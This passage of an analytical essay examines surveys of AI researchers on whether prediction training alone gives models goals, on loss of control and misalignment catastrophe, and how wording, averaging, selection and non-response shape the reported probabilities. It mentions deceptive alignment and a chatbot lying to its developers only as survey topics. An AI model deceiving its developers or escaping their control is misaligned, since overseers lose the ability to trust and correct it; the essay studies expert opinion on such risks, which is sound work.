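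The two questions are connected for people who think that only a very capable model could form goals, or hide them as deceptive alignment requires. If they doubt that scaling will produce such a model, they have a reason to give this version of A a lower probability. Even so, AAAI's question isn't specifically about scaling prediction, because by 2025 the current approaches also included reinforcement learning.

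Field's respondents were similarly doubtful, with only 27% agreeing that existing machine learning paradigms could produce general AI. The safety researchers among them agreed more strongly than the academics by over a full point on the five-point scale, more than three times the gap between the two groups on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. The comparison is rough because the survey included only seven safety researchers, but it suggests that the two groups may disagree more about how capable AI will become than about agency.

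The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* are only loosely comparable. An AAAI member could agree with the seven safety experts who expected the first human-level AI to be an improved language model and still say that scaling alone wouldn't be enough.

AI has become much more capable since AAAI's survey. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*). In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents had expected AI to take another 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem like this one. AAAI members who expected current approaches to stall well before this point have reason to reconsider. But the result doesn't show whether a pure predictor would have goals, because people chose the problem and set the agents to work on it.

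### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 survey responses from people who had recently published AI papers. The team, based at University College London, collected the responses in June and July 2024. One open-ended question asked about worries rather than predictions: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

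The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, existential risk in 3.4%, superintelligent or sentient AI in 2.0%, and people losing their agency or sense of meaning to automation in 1.0%. Together, these last four categories cover at most 10.4% of answers, slightly less than malicious use alone.

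O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it. One respondent dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue and worried instead about people using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit. That respondent probably gives little weight to A, or at least doesn't expect it to matter much.

But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other dangers are. Someone who gives a 10% chance that predictors will become dangerous agents could still name fraud as their greatest worry, because they regard widespread fraud as certain. In the large AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked about the long-term effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, and 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Many researchers may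 therefore take such a danger seriously without ranking it first.

In the London survey, 51% of respondents also agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. This is compatible with AAAI's result, because researchers may expect general intelligence to come from a new approach. Only about 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Expecting very capable AI seems to make people somewhat more likely to worry about losing control of it.

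Researchers who work on language may know most about what text prediction can do. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Grace and colleagues report in their journal article that 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The statement is about decisions that affect the world, but the system making them needn't have any goals. For example, an image classifier could start a war by mistaking a flock of birds for incoming missiles.

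Safety researchers and the wider community have answered fairly similar questions about losing control of AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 661 respondents estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 19%. The safety researchers who answered Bensinger's second question had given a median of 30%, but that question also covered many milder outcomes, which may explain some of the gap. Neither question concerned how an AI system would acquire its goals.

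*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who could revise their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasoning. They estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rating only the risks they had expertise in. For AI misalignment, the average estimate was about 17% if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific precautions, and 9% if they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

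These figures are high for such a short period, partly because the definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. A misaligned trading system could cause losses that large while pursuing a goal its owners had given it. The panel gave a higher probability, 21.5% without further precautions, to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities such as deception and self-replication. But that category included harm by people who misuse those capabilities, so the figure doesn't measure only the danger from AI with its own goals.

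The panel also included some safety researchers, among them Matt MacDermott, lead author on *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Saeri and colleagues report the experts' answers only in aggregate, so their results don't show whether the safety researchers on the panel expected misalignment more than the others.

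## How wording and arithmetic shape the number

If somebody surveyed researchers about reading A (goals from prediction training alone), the published figure would depend on the wording of the claim, the kind of answer respondents had to give, and how the organisers combined the answers, as well as on what respondents believe.

### The wording of the claim

Imagine a researcher who gives reading A a probability of 5%. She gives 30% to reading B, because she doubts that a predictor with scaffolding but no further training could handle long, complicated jobs. She gives 95% to reading C, in which reinforcement learning turns a pretrained model into an agent. A survey could get any of these numbers from her:

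- "Will supervised learning give a large model aims of its own?" She answers 5%.
- "Will a model with no training except supervised learning be able to work as an agent?" She answers 30%.
- "Will large-scale supervised learning lead to AI agents?" She answers 95%, because she expects developers to keep building agents from pretrained models.

The last wording is loose enough to fit all three readings. Suppose a hundred people with her beliefs answer it, and 40 of them take it to mean A, 35 B and 25 C. Their answers will range from 5% to 95%, with a median of 30% and a mean of about 36%. The field will look deeply divided even though everyone agrees. Testing the questions first can catch this problem. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts had people take a trial version of its surveys of AI researchers while talking aloud about what they thought each question meant.

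Even a question that clearly means A can leave out conditions that change the answer, such as a time limit or the scale of training. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a developer will train a predictor with its own goals, their probability that it happens is about 10% within ten years, 39% within fifty and 63% within a hundred. "Large-scale" could mean the size of today's biggest models or of any model that people could ever build, and the same person might give 1% for the first and 20% for the second.

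The number also depends on whether the question is about a typical predictor or about at least one of many. Suppose developers train fifty large predictors and each has a 2% chance of forming goals. The chance that at least one does is 64% if the outcomes are independent, but only 2% if all fifty are certain to turn out the same way. The outcomes probably aren't independent, because most of the uncertainty about A concerns how training works in general.

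Some questions add a clause such as "absent countermeasures". Without it, the answer depends partly on whether the respondent expects developers to take precautions. Suppose someone gives A a 20% chance if developers take no precautions and 4% if they do, and thinks there is a 75% chance that they will. That person would answer 20% to a question with the clause and 8% (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4%) to one without it. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the average estimate for a misalignment catastrophe was almost twice as high without extra precautions.

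### Dates and probabilities

Elicitation is the procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. A framing effect occurs when a change in wording or format changes the answers but not the substance of the question. The best-measured examples in this field come from questions about when AI will match people.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The other half estimated the probability that AI would reach it by fixed dates. Grace and colleagues found that the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people 17 years away, while the second group put it 34 years away.

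*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) finds the same effect in the unprocessed answers. The median respondent asked to name a year for a 50% chance chose 20 years ahead, while the median respondent asked for a probability 20 years ahead gave 30%. On the automation of shop assistants' work, the median probability given for 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of those asked to name a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

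AI Impacts didn't know which format was more accurate, so it gave them equal weight. Its headline date for the milestone, 2047, therefore depends partly on that decision. The choice of format could matter even more for reading A. "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" suggests that it eventually will, so someone who thinks prediction will never create goals has no natural answer. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every job, the median answer was 70 years away but the mean was about 784,000. A few people must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps because the form had no better way to answer "never".

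### Tasks and occupations

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs is larger still. In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 774 forecast when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found this surprising, because an occupation seems to be either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

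The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and put a date on it. They may then have felt that the date for "all jobs" had to be later. In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

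Only some of these would be framing effects. Someone who expects a war to interrupt research has good reason to give a later date if the question doesn't rule out such an interruption. But warm-up questions, which a survey about A would also need, shouldn't change anyone's belief about the final question. Respondents might give A a lower probability after considering a translation program and a speech recogniser than after reading about a chatbot lying to its developers.

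### One in how many?

The largest framing effect comes from a survey of the American public about human extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

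A critic of such surveys suggested that when a form asks for a percentage, people who consider something extremely unlikely pick a small-looking number between 1 and 99. If so, some low estimates for A are too high. "Not very likely" might become 2% on one form and 1 in 5,000 on another. However, the follow-up used tiny numbers as examples, which may have lowered the answers.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect changes its own results much. A respondent who really means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if people used 5% to mean "practically never" but meant 10% literally. An institute employee, replying to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views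 on the subject already, and among practised forecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. These arguments are reasonable, but it would be better to test the effect directly by giving each format to half of the respondents in a survey about A.

### Forecasting a vote

The institute also had trouble with a question about AI progress in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Experts and forecasters on a panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

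Readers on the EA Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose it. They would then predict that "rapid" gets 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, of the vote. Another member might be certain that progress will be moderate and still predict 26%, because they expect about a quarter of their colleagues to exaggerate. One of the forecasters who answered the question admitted misdescribing it.

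The critics also complained about the choice of scenarios. Because panel members had to pick the best match, a world with far less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. One reader thought the slow scenario was so ambitious that it would make rapid progress seem more normal. One of the white paper's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Two panel members could therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about what AI could already do.

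The institute corrected its description of the result, but its researchers defended the format, saying that they can check a forecast of a 2030 vote, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. This is a real advantage and would apply to A too, since researchers may still be arguing in 2030 about whether some model has goals. But a predicted vote on A would combine each respondent's belief about models with their opinion of other researchers. One critic suggested separating the two by asking for both the probability and the predicted vote.

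### Splitting a claim into steps

The probability that two things will both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. People often break this rule when extra detail makes a story easier to imagine. AI Impacts' respondents may have done so as a group. Each saw one of three versions of a question about AI leading to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% when the cause was "future AI advances" and 10% when it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", although that inability is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome.

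The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. In the first group, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median was 5% in the first group but 10% in the second, where slightly more than half gave at least 10%. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the wording of the first. Its median was also 5%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%.

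Estimators often split an argument into steps, give each a probability and multiply, as Carlsmith did with six premises. For reading A, the steps might be that training builds a planner inside the model, that the planner acquires goals about the outside world, and that those goals survive the rest of training. Splitting the argument forces people to examine each step and shows exactly where they disagree. But small errors compound. If each of six probabilities is 10% too high, their product is 77% too high.

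Splitting a claim into steps can lower the result because people dislike sounding certain. If someone's real probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%. If they cautiously write 85% for each, the product is 38%. Leaving out other ways for the claim to come true also makes the total too low. For example, a drive copied from human writing could satisfy A without the planner in the first step. If the planner route has a 4% chance, copying has a 3% chance, and the two can't both happen, the total is 7%.

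The product can also be too high. Someone who would give A a probability of 1% might consider four steps separately and put none of them below 50%. Four answers of 50% multiply to just over 6%.

A subtler mistake is to multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a planner forms and a 20% chance that the model has goals about the world, and thinks the goals can't exist without the planner. The chance of both is 20%, because every case with the goals also has the planner. Multiplying 40% by 20% gives 8%, which counts the doubt about the planner twice. The second number should be the chance of goals if a planner forms, which is 50%.

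The same problem arises when people combine answers to different survey questions. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander combined three results from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Half of the experts gave at least a 10% chance of AI surpassing humans within ten years. About 40% thought it more likely than not that such AI would rapidly become far more intelligent. And 70% thought an argument about misaligned goals pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Alexander multiplied these percentages to estimate that 14% of experts held all three views, which is a share of experts and not the probability of a disaster. He presented the figure as a rough guess because he didn't have the individual answers. The true share could be anything from zero to 40%, depending on how much the groups overlapped.

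### Whether there is a belief behind the number

All of this assumes that respondents already have a probability in mind, which a commenter on the EA Forum doubted. In the commenter's view, most machine learning researchers have no mental state that a probability of catastrophe would describe well. They distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence and tend not to consider the possibility at all, but they will still write a number if asked. Alexander similarly thought the gap between the 2016 forecasts for tasks (2062) and occupations (2139) made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion about the date.

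The concern is probably more serious for A than for catastrophe, because many respondents will never have considered pure predictors separately from the chatbots and agents they use.

AI Impacts replies that its results are steadier than this view suggests. Four questions about extremely bad outcomes all had median answers of 5% or 10%. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most had the same median as the whole sample, 5%. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This consistency is impressive, but 5% may simply be what educated people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", which would explain why people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else.

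Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that they are still useful because governments have to act on somebody's guess about AI, and because the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. Rough numbers are enough for the second purpose, but are less suitable for deciding whether A has a 2% or a 10% chance.

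*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. This is evidence against the idea that the participants had made up their numbers on the spot, though it could reflect stubbornness as much as knowledge.

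Changes in forecasts over time are just as ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute's panel expected AI to have more impact than it had expected nine months earlier. AI had improved in the meantime, so the panel had good reason to change its mind. A better test of whether answers are stable would be to ask the same people about A twice, a few weeks apart, with no important news in between. If someone's answer went from 3% to 25%, neither number would deserve much weight.

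### Three ways to average five answers

Suppose five researchers give reading A probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 23.6%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 10%.

For this method, each probability p first becomes odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 80% becomes 0.8/0.2, or 4, which means that the event is four times as likely to happen as not. The five answers become 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.4286 and 4. Multiplied together they make about 0.0000186, and the fifth root of that is 0.113. Turning these odds back into a probability gives

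0.113 / (1 + 0.113) ≈ 0.102, or about 10%.

The median describes a typical respondent well, and one careless or wild answer hardly affects it. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. If the researcher who gave 30% had given 99%, the median would still be 5%.

The mean makes sense if one of the five has the right model and there is no way to tell which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of having the right model, so the overall probability is the average of their answers. But differences between small probabilities barely affect the mean. If the lowest answer fell from 1% to 0.01%, the mean would fall from 23.6% to 23.4%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from about 10% to about 4%.

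That sensitivity is welcome if the person who gave 0.01% has strong evidence, but not if they are merely overconfident. The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If an experiment doubles everyone's odds on A, the geometric mean doubles too, so the answers can be averaged before or after the update with the same result. The order does matter with the ordinary mean, which is 23.6% here. Doubling the odds for that mean gives 38%, but updating the five answers separately and then averaging them gives 30%.

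Adamczewski considered all three methods for the AI Impacts data. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds directly, because for almost any year some respondents' probabilities were practically 0 or 1, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones, such as 1% for anything lower, avoids this problem, but the choice of limit then has a huge influence on the result. He found that the ordinary mean gave roughly the same forecasts as the geometric method would with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. He preferred the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement on the mean.

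The choice between mean and median can determine whether opinion seems to have changed. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

A single figure summarizes split opinion poorly. Adamczewski found that forecasts for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, so an average in the middle would describe hardly anyone. He recommends publishing the range alongside the single figure. When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the median probability of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but a quarter of experts were below 1% and a quarter were above 60%. The five imaginary researchers are also divided, and a report that gave only "5%" or "24%" would not show that division.

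### What gets lost in retelling

People usually repeat a survey's headline figure without the wording of the question. Adamczewski found that writers had reported AI Impacts' forecast for tasks far more widely than its forecast for occupations, so many readers will have seen the earlier date without learning that a similar question produced one 69 years later. AI Impacts warns that shortening "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "risk of extinction" can mislead readers, because respondents may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment.

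Sometimes an estimate is reported as the probability of a different event. A forum post's table of existential risk estimates listed Yoshua Bengio's as 10 to 50%. Bengio replied that this figure was for superhuman AI, not existential risk. It had come from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

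## Who answers, and how accurate such forecasters have been

Bengio's show of hands came from a room of reinforcement learning researchers, and a room of safety researchers would probably have produced a different figure. A survey's results can depend as much on who answers as on the questions. Some people join a field because they already hold a view, some never reply, some adjust their answers to suit an audience, and many have learned what they know from the same few essays. Even without these problems, a survey would be only as good as its respondents' judgment, and forecasts about AI have now tested that judgment many times.

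### How people come to work on AI safety

Suppose 1,000 machine learning researchers read the arguments for reading A and 100 find them plausible. Half of those 100 go into AI safety, along with 10 of the other 900. A survey of those 60 would find that 83% think A plausible, although the arguments persuaded only 10% of their readers. A commenter on the EA Forum made a similar complaint about people who quote surveys of safety researchers without a warning. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but it doesn't follow that most philosophers are.

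Selection doesn't mean the specialists are wrong, though. People who study volcanoes were probably interested in them beforehand, and they are still the best people to ask about an eruption. Outsiders may doubt a conclusion because they have never heard the argument for it, and most of Field's respondents knew no more about instrumental convergence than its name.

If unfamiliarity explains outsiders' doubts, learning the arguments should make them more worried. The surveys by Field and AI Impacts showed some link between familiarity and concern, but that may be because worried people read more about the arguments.

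The 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe is better evidence. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records), especially about AI, and months of discussion barely changed this. In a later project with 22 people, a worried group of specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Since the gap persisted after so much discussion, unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

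Two panels can give very different estimates even though a headline could describe either as "AI experts". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance that this would happen by 2050. Saeri and colleagues' experts had put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 2030 at between 9% and 17%, depending on precautions. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Saeri and colleagues counted large financial losses as catastrophes.

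Selection probably distorts answers about A less than answers about catastrophe, because someone who fears agents built with reinforcement learning has as much reason to join the field as someone who fears pure predictors. Researchers who specialise in deceptive alignment may be an exception, since few people would choose that subject if they thought it impossible. Asking newcomers about A in their first month and again two years later would help measure the selection effect by separating the views they arrived with from those they acquired.

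### Objections to the largest survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects criticisms of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds had influenced the questions. Both funders support a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, thought many of the survey's questions were written from the point of view of someone who already believed in existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully, and pointed out that nobody asked them to support their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at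 the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen or what the AI could do.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought, and that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. AI Impacts had also invited more people, from more conferences, than in earlier years.

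Grace's reply answers the suspicion about funding fairly well, because a funder can influence which questions a survey asks but can't make thousands of respondents answer 5%. It answers van Erven's complaint less well, and that complaint would apply equally to a survey that asked only whether prediction creates goals. A survey on whether supervised learning produces agents could specify how the goals would arise, such as through a drive copied from human writing or a planner that forms during training, and ask respondents for a sentence or two of reasons. Those reasons would also show which respondents had reinforcement learning in mind.

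### People who don't reply

Dietterich read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond either, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that habits like hers leave surveys with too many junior people and too many who are keen to be heard. But being too busy to reply has little to do with a person's opinion of AI. Refusals like Dietterich's are more serious, because if many sceptics decline on principle, the published figure will be too high.

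There is a way to calculate how much damage non-response could do. Clarke and colleagues invited 135 people and 75 replied. Imagine that 40 of the 75 had agreed with some claim, which is 53%. If all 60 of the others disagreed with it, the share among everyone invited would be 40/135, or 30%. If all 60 agreed, it would be 100/135, or 74%. In general, if N people receive an invitation, n reply and k of those agree, then

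k/N ≤ share of everyone invited ≤ (k + N − n)/N.

The distance between the two limits equals the fraction of people who didn't reply, here 44 percentage points. Inviting more people reduces it only if a larger fraction reply. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (14%) took part. If exactly half of those who took part had agreed with a claim, the share of all invited researchers who agreed could have been anything from 7% to 93%.

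The truth is unlikely to lie at either extreme, and evidence about the people who didn't reply can narrow the limits. The best method is to choose some of them at random and try hard to get their answers. Suppose Clarke and colleagues had done this with 20 of the 60, and 6 of the 20 agreed with the claim. The limits would then be 34% and 64%, whatever the remaining 40 thought. Because the 20 were chosen at random, their answers would also be a reasonable guide to what the other 40 thought. If 30% of all 60 agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 43%, ten percentage points below the figure from the original replies.

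Easier checks are less conclusive. Organisers can see whether people who replied only after several reminders differ from those who replied at once, since late repliers may resemble people who never reply. They can also compare respondents' employers with those of everyone contacted. About 15% of the people Bensinger contacted worked at MIRI, as did 19% of the respondents who named an employer. The small difference is reassuring because MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than everyone else, but 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer.

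About half of the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out partway, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating risks to human survival, and they may not have been typical of their fields.

### Adjusting an answer for the audience

A respondent to Clarke and colleagues' survey later wrote that they felt uneasy filling it in, because honest answers might make the respondent or the whole community look a bit weird. They answered honestly anyway, but found it odd to write 65% where reputable colleagues would probably write 10%. In conversation, however, they twice noticed afterwards that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within about ten years to people who seemed likely to be put off by high ones.

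Bensinger suggested that this kind of pressure arises because someone who calls a risk unlikely but still worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. His own survey may have created the opposite pressure, since respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high.

Comparing the two surveys shows how hard such pressure is to measure. Clarke and colleagues had also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median answer was 10%. Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them want, so it should have received lower answers, but its median was 30%. The median was still 26% among respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, so MIRI's staff don't account for the difference. Neither survey published names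 with its answers, so fear of publicity doesn't explain it either. One of the people behind the earlier survey attributed the gap to wording, chance and respondents' awareness of Bensinger's views.

Under reading A, a researcher at a safety organisation might not want to seem naive about deceptive alignment, while one at a machine learning conference might not want to seem to believe in science fiction. Both would be adjusting their answers to what they think their colleagues believe, and people are often wrong about that. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems with subjective experiences, participants predicted their own expert group's median estimate of the chance of such systems by 2040. Accurate predictions could earn them more money, but those who worked on AI research and policy predicted 32% on average, while their group's actual median was 50%.

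Bensinger, by contrast, overestimated agreement. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question, but only 58% of the relevant respondents did. If people move their answers towards a consensus they have misjudged, the results may seem to confirm that the consensus exists.

### Seventy-five readers of the same essays

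Combining many answers usually improves accuracy because people make different errors, which partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But most of the arguments about A come from a small number of posts and papers, so everyone persuaded by *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for example, could repeat the same mistake, and combining their answers wouldn't cancel it out.

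Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If n people answer, and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ, their combined answer is worth about as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 75 respondents and no correlation, the result is 75. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 4.7, and even a million respondents would be worth no more than five. Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about A, and measuring it would require knowing the right answer. It is unlikely to be close to zero.

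Deference causes the same problem more directly. Before Bensinger published his results, a forum user gave 4% as their own answer to his first question. The user based it on earlier estimates, one of which was "fairly arbitrary", while another may have come partly from a wish to be consistent with the philosopher Toby Ord. If several respondents defer to Ord in this way, a survey will count his opinion several times.

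Suppose three people think about A independently and arrive at 2%, 20% and 40%, and then six others adopt the first person's figure. The median of the three independent answers is 20%, but the median of all nine is 2%. A commenter on Bensinger's results suggested asking each person for two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The first would be more useful to combine, because the second already reflects some of the other respondents' answers. Respondents could still share a mistake they had all read in the same place, so it would also help to ask which arguments persuaded them.

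### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions in which collective forecasts generally met this standard but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

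Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that both AI experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than occurred. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

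The 2022 tournament had a similar outcome. It involved 169 people and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened on four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
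| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the outcomes weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four figures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts similarly see the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as one large surprise that affected many questions, and expect forecasts to be more accurate later.

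The forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

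The most accurate forecasts came from a group that may resemble AI safety researchers more closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions for 2025 by 421 people, mostly followers of AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual score of 82%) and too high for a programming test (88%, against 80.9%).

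The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their worry about AI evidently didn't stop them from predicting test scores well, but it may have led them to overestimate how many other people would worry.

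Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared events with some of the forecasts made by an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The institute doesn't seem to have published a full scoring of the panel. Benjamin Todd, a panel member, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

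Some forecasts were better than the medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030.

The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

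Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that September.

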